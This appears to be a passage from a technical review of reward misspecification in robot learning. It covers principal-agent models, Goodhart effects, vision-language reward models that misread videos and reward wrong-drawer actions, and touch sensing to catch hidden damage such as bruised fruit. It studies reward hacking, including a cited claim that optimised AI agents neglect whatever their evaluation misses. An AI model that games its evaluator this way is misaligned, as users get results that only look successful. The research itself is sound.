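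This result depends heavily on the assumption that every attribute always uses up the resource. Training doesn't reward a real peach robot for squeezing harder once extra force stops improving placement, so it needn't bruise every peach. With eggs, more careful handling doesn't worsen the visible result over much of the range of grip force.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the harm disappears if the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, as the weak gripper does for bruising. Alternatively, a person can keep updating the goal to include the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource. This guarantees improvement if the robot changes the world slowly enough and sacrifices omitted attributes only when the goal benefits. But the person in their model sees the full state before each update. Someone watching the peach robot through the same camera wouldn't know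 when to add bruising to the goal.

Economists studied the problem earlier, with employees in place of robots. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider teachers whose pay depends on test scores. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would give up on curiosity and creative thinking to drill the skills in the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom ask how strong the incentive should be when an employer can measure only one of two activities. If the measurement is perfect, the best rate of pay for the measured activity is

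B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured activity, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured one. C₁₂ is how much effort on one activity raises the worker's cost of extra effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of extra unmeasured effort rises as the worker does more of it. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort crowds out. If care is worth twice as much as speed, and each unit of speed crowds out half a unit of care, the best piece rate for speed is zero. When the two activities support each other, as with eggs, C₁₂ is negative and the best incentive is stronger than it would be for the measured activity alone.

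Their most striking case is a home contractor whose courtesy and attention to detail are essential but can't be measured, while finishing on time can be. The contractor will happily work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how those hours are divided between the tasks. With any bonus for punctuality, however small, the contractor puts all their effort into finishing on time, which makes the job worthless. The best contract of the kind they study is therefore a fixed wage, even for a contractor who doesn't mind financial risk.

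The comparison with a trained robot holds where the physical task forces a trade-off and the reward covers one side of it. In other respects the robot is different:

- The contractor on a fixed wage follows instructions about how to divide the hours. A robot that gets no reward just keeps its starting policy, which is only as careful as the demonstrations were.
- The contractor's whole effort shifts at the slightest bonus, while the penalty makes the robot shift gradually. At β = 1 the firm grip gains only one percentage point.
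- A fixed wage for a robot means no training, so the clumsy robot would go on fumbling. Its best incentive is weak but not zero.
- An employer can't redesign the worker, but an engineer can limit the gripper or leave the force to a separate controller that the score doesn't train. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's own advice to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to another.

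*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) presents a result about capabilities that parallels the case for weak incentives. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a flawed reward causes catastrophe unless the reward carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. But some flawed reward still improves on the status quo if engineers constrain the agent's capabilities enough, which the paper calls "Goldilocks' Law".

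*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) makes the stronger claim that any optimised agent will put too little effort into whatever its evaluation doesn't cover. It applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI agents. A fraction λ of the agent's motivation comes from the evaluation and the rest from the user's real goals, and the agent divides a fixed budget of effort among separate dimensions of quality. The model therefore assumes that the dimensions compete for effort, because effort on one can never improve another. Wang and Huang acknowledge that overlap between dimensions weakens the effect, though they expect some of it to remain.

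Even when the distortion is unavoidable, it may be small. Suppose two dimensions matter equally but only one is evaluated, quality is the square root of effort, and λ = 0.5. The agent then puts 80 percent of its effort into the evaluated dimension instead of the optimal 50 percent, and the user loses only about 5 percent of the attainable value. The loss is much larger with the peach robot because each gain in placement causes so many bruises.

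### Why a small error in the score is not enough

Engineers usually judge a learned score by its average error on data from the starting policy. On that data, the calibrated peach score of 0.9135 differs from the true average value of each grip by only 0.07 per attempt. Once the robot always uses the firm grip, the same score is off by 0.71. If the firm grip had made up 0.5 percent of the starting data instead of 5 percent, the calibrated score's initial error would have been less than 0.01, but maximising the score would still have led to the same bad policy.

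*Regret* is the difference between the true value of the best policy and that of the policy training finds. Luo and colleagues cite *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) for the result that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret after optimisation. The peach arithmetic shows one way this happens. A behaviour that is rare in the data adds little to the average error, even when its score is badly wrong, and training can then make that behaviour common.

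One remedy is to keep refitting the score as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this by giving more weight to the old examples that the new policy would be more likely to produce. This method improved results for summarisation and chatbots, but it can't help the peach robot, because a refitted score, like a recalibrated one, still gives both grips the same points for a packed peach.

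A small error in the learned reward can even lead to the worst possible policy. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) describe a world with three states. The goal state gives a large reward M, but afterwards the agent has to wait a long time in a neutral state. To reach the goal, it must pass through an intermediate state with a reward of −1. Suppose the learned reward is correct except in the intermediate state, where it is M/20. If M is large and the wait is long enough, the agent gets more learned reward by staying in the intermediate state forever, but its true average reward is −1, the lowest possible. People comparing short clips can cause such errors because they tend to favour clips that look promising as well as clips that are already good. The theorem covers only this example, but a robot that gets points for nearly finishing could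 fail in the same way.

Whether the penalty on moving away from the starting policy protects enough depends on the kind of error in the reward. According to Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, relaxing the penalty leads to ever higher utility if the error has light tails, meaning extreme errors are very rare. With heavy tails, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward models they measured were consistent with light tails, but this is only partly reassuring for camera scores. The peach score stays between 0 and 1, so it has no extreme errors, yet training on it still does harm because it overrates the firm grip every time.

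*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) measures the problem on simulated robots that search for good actions instead of retraining. At each step, a planner samples 256 short plans close to what a copied policy would do. It weights each plan by exp(score/λ), so λ plays the role of β, and takes the first action of the weighted average. The planner uses the exact simulator, so any failure comes from the learned scorer.

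For a drawer-opening task, one of the researchers labelled 300 pairs of clips. Excluding ties, about 98 percent of the labels matched the true ranking. The copied policy opened the drawer in all 10 runs and the gentlest search opened it in all 20, but at every λ of 0.1 or below, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. Across the tasks, harder search cut the true return by up to 76 percent, while the scorers' accuracy on labels they hadn't trained on stayed between 0.75 and 0.97. More labels helped only sometimes. With 2,000 synthetic labels, hard search became safe for the drawer task but still cut the return from 977 to 319 in a plate-sliding task.

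Bakshi and Bose also prove when a planner can be sure of a gain. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scorer's error across the sampled plans, and let s measure how far the weights are from equal. The true gain can fall short of the gain in score by as much as σs, and the gain in score is at most s times the standard deviation of the scores. So if the errors vary as much as the scores do, no choice of weights guarantees any improvement. The guarantee depends on the scorer's error on the plans under consideration, which its accuracy on old labels doesn't reveal.

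They turned this into a rule for how hard to search, estimating σ from 100 pairs of sampled plans ranked by true return. The rule was the safest remedy they tested and kept 86 to 94 percent of the copied policy's return on the drawer and plate tasks. On a deployed robot, a person would have to rank the plans, and Bakshi and Bose warn that the rule can't detect a bias the person shares with the scorer. Someone who ranks peach-packing plans from the camera's pictures would also prefer the firm grip, so the estimated error would be small and the rule would let the robot search hard.

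## Misread images and missing information

Suppose a scorer reads the final frames from the peach camera without error, giving 1 for a peach in the box and 0 for a peach left on the table. While the robot mostly uses the gentle grip, this score separates good attempts from bad ones well, with an AUROC of 0.92. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen good case scores above a randomly chosen bad one, counting ties as half. Between sound and bruised peaches in the box, though, the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing, because they look identical on camera.

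Luo and colleagues measured a similar pair of numbers for a reward model judging a robot's attempts to open a drawer. The AUROC was 0.850 over all attempts, but only 0.539 for distinguishing successes from attempts in which the robot opened the wrong drawer. A better model could have detected the wrong drawer, which was in plain view, whereas no model could detect the bruises, even though the two scorers seem to have the same weakness in a results table.

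The average squared error of a score separates into two parts. Let m(o) again be the average true value of the cases that look like o. Then

E[(r(o) − R(s))²] = E[(r(o) − m(o))²] + E[(m(o) − R(s))²].

(The cross term is zero because, among cases that look alike, R(s) averages m(o).) The first part comes from misreadings and wrong beliefs about what the camera doesn't show, so a better scorer can remove it. The second part is the missing information, and it is the same for every scorer that gets these images. For packed peaches, which are worth 1 or −1, this part is 1 − 0.9135² = 0.17 in the starting data. It rises to 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 if the robot always uses the firm grip, even though the camera hasn't changed.

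### How well models read robot videos

In January 2026, Lee and colleagues tested 22 vision-language models on RoboRewardBench, their benchmark of 2,831 videos of real robots. Each model received an instruction and a video and predicted a grade from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). The researchers scored each model by its average distance from the correct grade. If all five grades were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2.

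The paper's own model, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest error, at 0.665, and the worst model had an error of 1.607. No model did well on every set of videos. GPT-5 had an error of 0.28 on one set of robot videos and 1.37 on another, and RoboReward 8B had an error of 1.39 on videos of two robot arms handling a towel.

Some of the mistakes are easy for a person to catch. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robot data, gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that toppled over beside a drawer without opening it, and 2 to a robot that pulled the same drawer open. When Lee and colleagues prompted the model to describe the first video, its output described the gripper closing around the handle and dragging the box. They suggest that the model filled in a typical story from partial evidence.

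Reward models that judge videos more accurately also train better robots. In simulation, Lee and colleagues trained robots on reward models of varying accuracy, and accuracy on held-out videos correlated with the robots' final performance at 0.83. They also trained a real arm to open a drawer. Its success rate rose from 10 percent to 45 percent with the Gemini model as the reward, 80 percent with RoboReward 8B and 90 percent with a person's judgement, in 20 trials each. But these experiments measured only whether the robot did the task, so they don't show that a more accurate reward model also prevents hidden damage.

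Newer models make fewer mistakes on the same benchmark. *FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of 0.400 for its own reward model, 0.554 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and between 0.68 and 0.88 for five other general-purpose models. Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable, because the procedure affects them a lot. *D&A* (2026), which separates describing a video from grading it, reports 0.63 with GPT-6 Astra. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), computing a continuous score from RoboReward 8B reduced its error from 1.11 to 0.72.

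GPT-6 Astra is the strongest at ranking attempts. Leng and colleagues report that it reaches a Kendall correlation of 0.823 on a test set from *Robometer*. This is the share of pairs ordered correctly minus the share ordered incorrectly, so if there were no ties, about 91 percent of pairs would be correct. Test sets can leak into training data, though, and *D&A* suspects that Google's Gemini 4 Argon trained on this one.

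Finding the moment something goes wrong is much harder. Leng and colleagues had people label each half-second step in 40 recordings of two-armed robots. Their model found 53 percent of the failure steps but also marked about 11 percent of normal steps as failures. None of the other models found more than 12 percent of the failure steps, and GPT-6 Astra found none. In one example, it described a component falling but didn't label the step a failure, so the error was in grading the event, not detecting it.

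### The wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues studied what happens when a robot trains on a reward model with this kind of weakness. Their main reward model was Robometer, which learned from more than a million recordings covering 21 kinds of robot. It learned partly by comparing pairs of videos. Some pairs showed two different tasks, to teach it that doing the wrong task well earns no reward.

The robot was told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open. An attempt counted as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. It counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the middle drawer ended less open than that and the robot opened the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further. Luo and colleagues based these labels on the drawers' positions in the simulator. Robometer was given only eight camera frames and the instruction.

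Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2 percent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 percent. The table gives the percentage-point changes after training on each reward. The last row is a control that used the simulator's own measurement of the middle drawer.

| Reward used in training | Successes | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
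| Simulator's measurement | +13.9 | +1.6 |

An engineer who watched only the success rate would have seen steady improvement. The reward model's accuracy also looked good, because most failures were easy to spot. Of the 424 failures before training, 352 involved neither drawer opening far enough to count, and Robometer separated these from successes with an AUROC of 0.914. The other 72 were wrong-drawer failures, for which the AUROC was 0.539. The overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by their shares of the failures: 0.83 × 0.914 + 0.17 × 0.539 = 0.850. The perfect peach scorer reaches 0.92 for the same reason, because peaches left on the table are easy to tell from sound ones in the box.

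Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. Training favours attempts that score higher than those they are compared with, so both successes and wrong-drawer failures became more common, even though the failures scored slightly lower than the successes on average.

The problem also appeared when Luo and colleagues ran the policies on a real arm and cabinet, with 120 trials for each condition. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 percent before training to 24.2 percent after training on Robometer, but only to 10.0 percent after training on the simulator's measurement. The 95 percent interval for the 14.2-point gap between the two trained policies is wide, at about 4 to 25 points, but excludes zero. The success rate rose from 10.8 percent to 17.5 percent with Robometer and 20.0 percent with the simulator's measurement, but there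 were too few trials to tell whether the two trained policies differ in success rate.

The upper drawer was in view throughout, so this is a misreading. To find out what was misread, Luo and colleagues used Robometer to rescore the same frames with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher than those that had opened the top one, 0.75 against 0.60. Robometer distinguished opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but did not identify which drawer the instruction named. They recommend training on examples of the same action applied to another object in the scene, which would match this failure more closely than pairs of unrelated tasks.

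### Predicting the failure and repairing it

If this explanation is right, we should be able to predict before any training which failures a reward model will encourage. Luo and colleagues tested this on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore a decoy cube. The untrained robot chose between the cubes mainly by position, so stacking the decoy competed with stacking the target. Robometer gave higher scores when the stacked cube came from one of the two positions, whether it was the target or the decoy.

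Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that training would increase wrong stacks when a near-red decoy occupied the favoured position, but not when the cubes swapped places. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent in the first arrangement and fell from 18 percent to zero in the second. A third arrangement put the decoy back in the favoured position, but used a mix of near-red and blue decoys. Robometer distinguished blue from red well enough to favour the target's position overall, so the researchers predicted no increase. Wrong stacks again fell from 18 percent to zero.

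Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check. An engineer runs the untrained policy once, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores every attempt with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with, training will probably make them more common. The prediction was correct in all nine studies, and in seven of them the researchers made it before training. The check requires labels for 120 to 512 attempts, while a single training run uses 5,040 attempts. In a related set of drawer experiments, the rule's measure had a correlation of 0.80 with the later change in wrong-drawer failures, compared with only 0.10 for the AUROC between successes and wrong-drawer failures.

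The check can flag only the failures that someone labels. For the physical robot, a person could label failures by watching the videos, because a wrong drawer is visible. In videos of peaches, the same person would not see the bruises and would label bruised peaches as successes, so the check would pass.

Luo and colleagues also found a fix that needs no labels, as long as training is done in a simulator. After each attempt, the program returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, renders the frames again and gives them to the same Robometer. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer now looks as if nothing happened. With this reward, successes on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, incorrect stacks disappeared and success rose from 19 to 82 percent. On the physical robot,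 policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials.

Two controls show that moving objects back made the difference. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back didn't help. Giving zero reward whenever an unnamed object moved didn't help either, because 85 of the untrained robot's 88 successes had also nudged another drawer. Training with that rule reduced the successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

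### Telling the two failures apart

One way to tell a misread image from missing information is to keep the images fixed and change the scorer. In an example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a robot told to put an onion in a pot moved an egg instead and left the onion on the table. RoboReward 8B gave the video 5 out of 5, but another model correctly gave it 1, so the video contained enough information to grade it correctly.

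Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale in *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*. They showed models two frames from a simulated kitchen task and asked which showed more progress. Gemini 3 was right 54.7 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on successes and failures of the same robot, was right 93.6 percent of the time. Most of Gemini 3's errors were therefore misreadings. Some of the remaining errors may come from missing information. The training pairs matched each successful run, frame by frame, with a failed run from the same starting arrangement, and the images from the start of two such runs show little or nothing about which will fail.

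Rewording an instruction can be enough to make a model's judgements more accurate. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot to assemble a nut, using a vision-language model to judge success. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never succeeded, because the model often reported success too early. They then had a second model rewrite the instruction, tested each version on clips from a few demonstrations and kept the changes that reduced false reports of success. With the new wording, the same model judged the same images more accurately.

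If a new scorer does better in this test, the old one was making avoidable mistakes, but if it does no better, the information may be missing or the new scorer may not be good enough. Any improvement may also depend on how the robot currently behaves. For example, a scorer trained on cut-open peaches might learn that firmly gripped fruit tends to land near the edge of the box, which would help it find bruises only until the robot learned to put the fruit somewhere else.

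An AUROC reliably below 0.5 can indicate that a scorer is misreading the images. Missing information can lower the AUROC to 0.5 but not reliably below it, because a score that is usually backwards becomes informative when reversed. In a second drawer layout, Luo and colleagues found that Robometer ranked successes above wrong-drawer failures only 37 percent of the time. They also subtracted its score for "open the top drawer" from its score for "open the middle drawer", which gave an AUROC of 0.19 in the first layout. Reversing that subtraction would give 0.81 from the same frames, so the frames must contain a good deal of information about which drawer moved.

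Another test keeps the scorer and adds a camera view or a sensor. If the peach scorer also received a force reading that identified the grip, its AUROC for distinguishing sound from bruised peaches in the starting data would rise from 0.5 to 0.76. It wouldn't reach 1, because some gently packed peaches are bruised and most firmly packed ones are sound. The reading will only help if the engineer retrains the scorer to use it.

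But an improvement in this test doesn't prove that anything was missing from the original pictures. When Luo and colleagues kept Robometer and changed its pictures, its scores improved because the new pictures made the wrong drawer easier to recognize. The original pictures had shown the wrong drawer too.

The most direct approach is to estimate how well anyone could predict the hidden outcome from the images. This requires measuring outcomes some other way, such as by cutting peaches open. An engineer can train the best available predictor on these outcomes and test it on new cases, but a poor result doesn't rule out a better predictor. Comparing cases that look alike gives firmer evidence. Suppose a fraction p of the peaches that produce the same image are bruised. Two peaches chosen at random from that group will differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and the lowest possible average squared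 error in predicting bruising (coded as 0 or 1) from the image is half that, p(1 − p).

In the starting data, 4.3 percent of packed peaches are bruised, so about 8 percent of pairs have one bruised and one unbruised peach, and the error can't go below 0.04. With the firm grip, 48 percent of pairs differ this way and the minimum error is 0.24. Real photographs never match exactly, so someone has to judge which differences matter. In a simulator, the engineer can avoid this problem by copying a state, changing only the bruise and rendering the camera image again. If every pixel is the same, no model can use that image to tell the two states apart.

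### Borderline cases

Whether information is missing depends on what the scorer receives. If the gripper blocks the camera in the last frame, that frame alone doesn't show whether the peach is in the box or on the floor. If earlier frames show the peach landing in the box and the scorer receives the whole video, the information is available, and a wrong answer is a misreading. Sampling can also leave information out. Robometer received eight frames from 300 steps in the drawer experiment, so an object could slip and recover between two frames without either frame showing it. Using more frames would fix that, but using a larger model wouldn't.

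Depth from a single camera, which caused trouble for the evaluators of the 2017 grasping robot, can be either misread or missing from the image. Shadows, the apparent size of the fingers, or the way an object moves when the gripper pulls may show whether the gripper is around the object or in front of it. If they do, a scorer that ignores them is misreading the image. If the engineer can move the gripper a centimetre towards the camera without changing the picture in any usable way, the information is missing and a second view is the right fix. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) give their reward model two views for this reason, one of them from the gripper.

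In Krack and colleagues' results, the model ranked pairs of simulated states correctly more than 80 percent of the time over a wide range of reward differences, but its accuracy fell for the largest differences, which ought to be the easiest. They explain that two states can look similar and still have very different rewards, and that the model can't find the exact frame in which an object slips from the gripper. Missing a slip is a misreading if the object has already moved by a few pixels. If the grip has loosened but nothing has moved yet, the image lacks the information, although the next frames may supply it.

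Missing a faint cue counts as misreading the image, even if people miss it too, as long as some model could use it. Sudhakar and colleagues point out that a gripper misaligned by one millimetre can make an attempt fail, and their fine-tuned model was much better than Gemini 3 at judging such small differences. If bruised peaches change colour slightly within a minute and the camera records it, the images contain the information needed to identify them, even if no inspector notices. If the camera's compression removes the colour change, that information is missing from the images.

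Overlooking a visible slip is a misreading too, even though the slip only makes a bruise more likely.

### What labels from video leave out

A benchmark can measure missing information only if its labels come from better evidence than the scorer receives. If the label comes from a person who watched the same video as the model, and both give a neat box of bruised peaches 5 out of 5, the benchmark records no error.

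RoboRewardBench has this limitation, though not all of its labels started with someone watching a video. Lee and colleagues automatically gave successful demonstrations a 5. For another set of recordings, they used scores from the robots' evaluators, who may have known things the camera didn't show. The remaining labels came from the edited instructions and shortened videos used as examples of failure. A language model checked these and was instructed to reject any case where the details needed to judge success weren't visible.

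One person compared each test video with its label, and Lee and colleagues discarded every example where the two didn't match. This makes the benchmark a cleaner test of reading video, but it removes the cases that would show when a video is missing information. Suppose an evaluator had given a box of peaches a 1 after finding bruises that the video didn't show. The person checking the video would see a good result, and Lee and colleagues would discard the example. If the evaluator had missed the bruises and given the box a 5, the example would stay, with the wrong label.

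Human labels don't always have this problem. In Leng and colleagues' test, people labeled individual moments retrospectively, so a later frame could expose a mistake that was invisible when it happened. Such labels can show that a scorer limited to the earlier frames lacks information, but they can't include damage that never appears in the recording.

Luo and colleagues and Krack and colleagues both use simulator labels, which don't depend on what anyone can see. In principle, these labels can reveal missing information, but only about the facts they record. In the drawer experiment, a robot that strained the handle while opening the right drawer would still count as a success. Measuring how much the peach camera misses requires cutting open a random sample of packed peaches and keeping the cases where the video doesn't match the fruit.

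## Force, hidden damage and contamination in physical tasks

Engineers can use other methods to measure some of what a camera misses. A sensor in the gripper records force, checking stored fruit after a few days reveals bruises, and a swab picks up bacteria from a table that looks clean. Researchers have measured force and delayed bruising in tests with real robots, and their results show how much attempts that all look successful can differ.

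### Rewards learned from touch

A camera often loses sight of the contact just when the contact begins to matter. The object may then be out of view or changing shape, and success may depend on where the contact is, whether it is stable and how large the force becomes (Shan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Their survey, *Learning Physical Interaction*, covers 53 papers on robots that use force sensors, which measure the overall push and twist at the wrist or joints, or tactile sensors, which record the pattern of pressure on a fingertip.

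Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TaRL*, use touch to compute the reward itself. They put a tactile sensor on each finger of a gripper and recorded how the sensor surfaces deformed during successful and failed attempts. They trained a network to predict progress from these recordings, using the same time-based labels as visual progress models. They labelled failed attempts 0 throughout, and used recordings that run forwards and then backwards to teach the network that progress can be lost.

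The researchers compared TaRL with ReWiND, an earlier model of the same design that learns from video. In a successful run of a simulated gear assembly, the visual reward rose quickly and levelled off once the gripper reached the part, while the touch reward kept rising until the robot finished the task. This is only one run, but the result is plausible because most of the remaining assembly happens between surfaces the camera can't see.

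Adding TaRL's reward also made training more successful. Success at threading a nut rose from 34 to 56 percent in simulation, and success at picking up a cube rose from 37 to 97 percent on a real robot. The real robot's success rate rose by 45 percentage points for picking up a peg, but by only 10 points for inserting it. The comparison robots trained without any learned progress reward, so these gains don't show how much better touch is than vision. In separate simulations, Wu and colleagues trained robots with the visual reward and found that adding the touch reward sped up learning.

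Some of TaRL's advantage comes from working at new object positions, which has little to do with hidden contact. When the researchers moved the objects to new positions, the gap between ReWiND's scores for successful and failed attempts shrank from 0.5 to 0.1, even though they had trained it on several positions. TaRL learned from a single position and still worked at the others, because a grasp feels much the same anywhere on the table.

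TaRL can't by itself penalise a robot for squeezing too hard. Before the network gets a recording, the program divides every reading by the largest one in the sequence, which removes the absolute force. If a firm grip deformed the sensors twice as much as a gentle one at every point and every moment, the two recordings would be identical after this step. A real firm grip would probably leave some trace, since it spreads the contact over a larger area. But the labels don't penalise rough handling either. A demonstration counts as successful if the robot completed the task, so a rough success teaches the network the same rising score as a gentle one.

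The researchers had a good reason to remove absolute force. Removing it helps the reward transfer between objects that need different forces, and a model trained on placing a box also helped a robot learn to place a can. But without absolute force, TaRL's reward doesn't account for bruises, even though TaRL adds touch to the observation. TaRL helps the robot learn more quickly to do things that someone could already check, such as lifting a cube.

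### When touch misses the goal

A robot that relies on touch alone may handle objects well but still do the wrong task. Wu, Si and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch* with ViTaL, a method that improves a robot's choices without retraining it.

The robot's existing policy first proposes ten action sequences. A learned model predicts what the cameras and the fingertip sensor would record during each. Robometer, the visual reward model from the drawer experiments, then scores the predicted images, and the robot keeps the sequence with the highest score. Finally, a touch scorer adjusts the first eight actions so that the predicted touch readings better match a phrase such as "grasp lightly".

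The tasks were wiping marks off a whiteboard, inserting a peg and moving liquid between cups with a dropper. With only the visual score, the robot could reach the correct mark but press too lightly to erase it, or reach the correct cup but squeeze the dropper so hard that it spilled. With only the touch score, it could press properly but wipe the wrong region, or hold the dropper well but carry it to the wrong cup. With both scores, success rose from 30 to 90 percent for wiping, from 40 to 80 percent for the peg and from 30 to 75 percent for the dropper. Each rate comes from 20 trials.

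Adding the two scores together performed worse by at least 20 percentage points. According to the researchers, the visual score could dominate the total, so the robot chose actions that looked right but made poor contact. Adding a force term to the peach robot's score could cause the same problem if the term is too small to change which grip the robot chooses.

Like image-based scorers, the touch scorer made mistakes. On real touch readings, it ranked pairs of attempts the same way people did about 78 percent of the time, compared with about 83 percent for Robometer on real images.

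A half-erased mark and a spill are both visible afterwards, so a camera could score these results correctly. Predicting from the images that a grip is about to cause a spill is much harder. These outcomes are still less hidden than a bruise, because the robot's mistake soon becomes visible without any extra sensor.

### Touch that helps the robot but not the scorer

Other studies give the touch readings to the policy and leave the scoring unchanged. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) trained robots to imitate demonstrations, with and without touch sensors and a wrist camera. All the robots also had two other camera views.

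| Task | Neither | Wrist camera | Touch sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a marker out of an opaque bag | 22% | 50% | 82% |
| Insert a plug | 15% | 33% | 47% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 22% | 47% | 72% |

The advantage of touch over the wrist camera was statistically significant for the bag and the whiteboard, but not for the plug. The robots became better at the tasks, but the criteria for success stayed the same. For example, the robot succeeded at wiping if it erased at least half of the marked area.

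One of the study's other tasks did count rough handling as failure. The robot had to put a sponge in a box without deforming it. Like a broken egg, a squashed sponge is visible, so the score can include the damage. The robot succeeded in 22 of 25 trials with touch and 19 of 25 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Better sensing doesn't guarantee gentler handling, either. In *ContactDP*, Xing, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained robots by imitation to push industrial connectors together, and recorded the force of each attempt. The robot succeeded in 59 percent of attempts with a camera alone, and in 98 percent when it also had a force sensor and touch sensors.

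Among the successful attempts with a 6-pin connector, the average peak force was 12.1 newtons with the camera alone and 5.2 newtons with all the sensors. (A newton is about the weight of a small apple.) A fully inserted connector looks the same either way. But with the other two connectors, using all the sensors raised the average peak, from 2.5 to 3.6 newtons for the 15-pin connector and from 3.7 to 5.0 newtons for the 4-pin one. The 4-pin result may be partly a selection effect, because the robot inserted that connector in only 40 percent of attempts with the camera alone, and those may have been the easy ones.

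The two uses of touch can also complement each other. In Wu and colleagues' TaRL experiments, adding the touch reward made training faster and more successful even when the policy already received touch readings directly. The reward provided information about which kinds of contact led to success.

### How firmly to grip a fruit

A robot can grip a fruit with far more force than it needs and still lift it. *How Firm Should a Grasp Be?* (Beveridge and Nayar, 2026) measures this excess force for several ways of controlling a gripper.

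The least force that will hold an object depends on its weight, its friction and how far it flattens against the fingers. In their model, the grip holds when

μF + τA ≥ mg.

F is the grip force, μ the coefficient of friction, A the area of contact and mg the weight. The term τA is the extra hold from a larger contact area, so a soft object can need less force than a hard one of the same weight.

The robot starts without measurements of these properties, so it identifies the kind of fruit with a camera and uses a range of typical values. As the fingers close, touch sensors measure how quickly the contact area grows, which helps the robot estimate the stiffness. As it lifts the fruit, any stretching or slipping at the fingertips helps it estimate the weight and friction. It keeps adjusting the force to its latest estimate of the minimum needed.

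Beveridge and Nayar tested the controllers on 5,000 simulated objects. To find the true minimum for each one, they reduced the force until the object slipped.

| Grip | Successful lifts | Average excess force per finger |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 3 newtons | 100% | 2.07 N |
| Force suited to the average fruit of that type | 89% | 0.22 N |
| Tighten when a change in contact area suggests slipping | 93% | 0.10 N |
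| Adaptive grip | 95% | 0.21 N |
| Adaptive grip with a safety margin | 99% | 0.61 N |

An engineer who ranked these grips by successful lifts would choose the constant-force grip, which applies by far the most excess force. This is an inference from the researchers' numbers, since they don't discuss training on a visual score. The choice resembles the one between the two grips in the peach calculation, except that here the robot can be much gentler and lose very few successful lifts.

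That difference affects how strongly training would favour the rougher grip. Suppose a robot starts out using the constant and adaptive grips half the time each, and its score is the rate of successful lifts. Training with a penalty on change multiplies the odds of the constant grip by exp(0.05/β), where 0.05 is the gap in success rate. The constant grip's share rises only to 62 percent at β = 0.1 and to 73 percent at β = 0.05. If the alternative is the adaptive grip with a safety margin, the gap is about one percentage point and the shares are 52 and 55 percent. With no penalty on change, the robot would still end up using only the constant grip in both cases.

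A small penalty for excess force would reverse the ranking. The adaptive grip scores higher than the constant one if the penalty per excess newton is more than 0.05 / (2.07 − 0.21), or about 0.027 of a successful lift. With the safety margin, the threshold is about 0.007, though the table's rounding makes this figure very imprecise. As with the peaches, a rough measure of force would be enough.

Excess force is only a proxy for damage, since some fruit can take an extra 2 newtons without harm, so Beveridge and Nayar also looked for bruises. Immediately after grasping an apple, they projected a fine pattern of light onto it and photographed how the light scattered under the skin. Uneven scattering suggests uneven water content, which goes along with bruising. The constant grip and the grip based on the average fruit both left signs of damage that the eye couldn't see, while the adaptive grip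 left none.

They also photographed bananas a day after grasping them. The grip based on the average fruit left a bruise, while the adaptive grip left no visible mark. These pictures show individual fruit, so they don't measure how often each grip causes damage, but they do show that the average excess in the table can be misleading. The two grips had almost the same average excess, 0.22 newtons for the grip based on the average fruit and 0.21 for the adaptive grip, but a force that is right on average can still be too weak for some bananas and too strong for others.

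### Damage that appears later

Some bruises become visible only after the robot has been scored. Patel, Vazquez Pantoja and colleagues (2025), in *ANGEL*, tested a soft gripper that closes around a fruit like a drawstring bag. A person pulled 56 tomatoes from their vines with the gripper in hand. None had visible damage at harvest, but after five days 2 of the 23 medium-sized tomatoes and 3 of the 33 small ones were bruised, about 9 percent overall.

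The bruises were only 2 to 4 millimetres long and didn't lead to mould or decay. The study had no hand-picked tomatoes for comparison, so the gripper may not have caused all the bruises. Because the sample was so small, the true bruising rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 19 percent.

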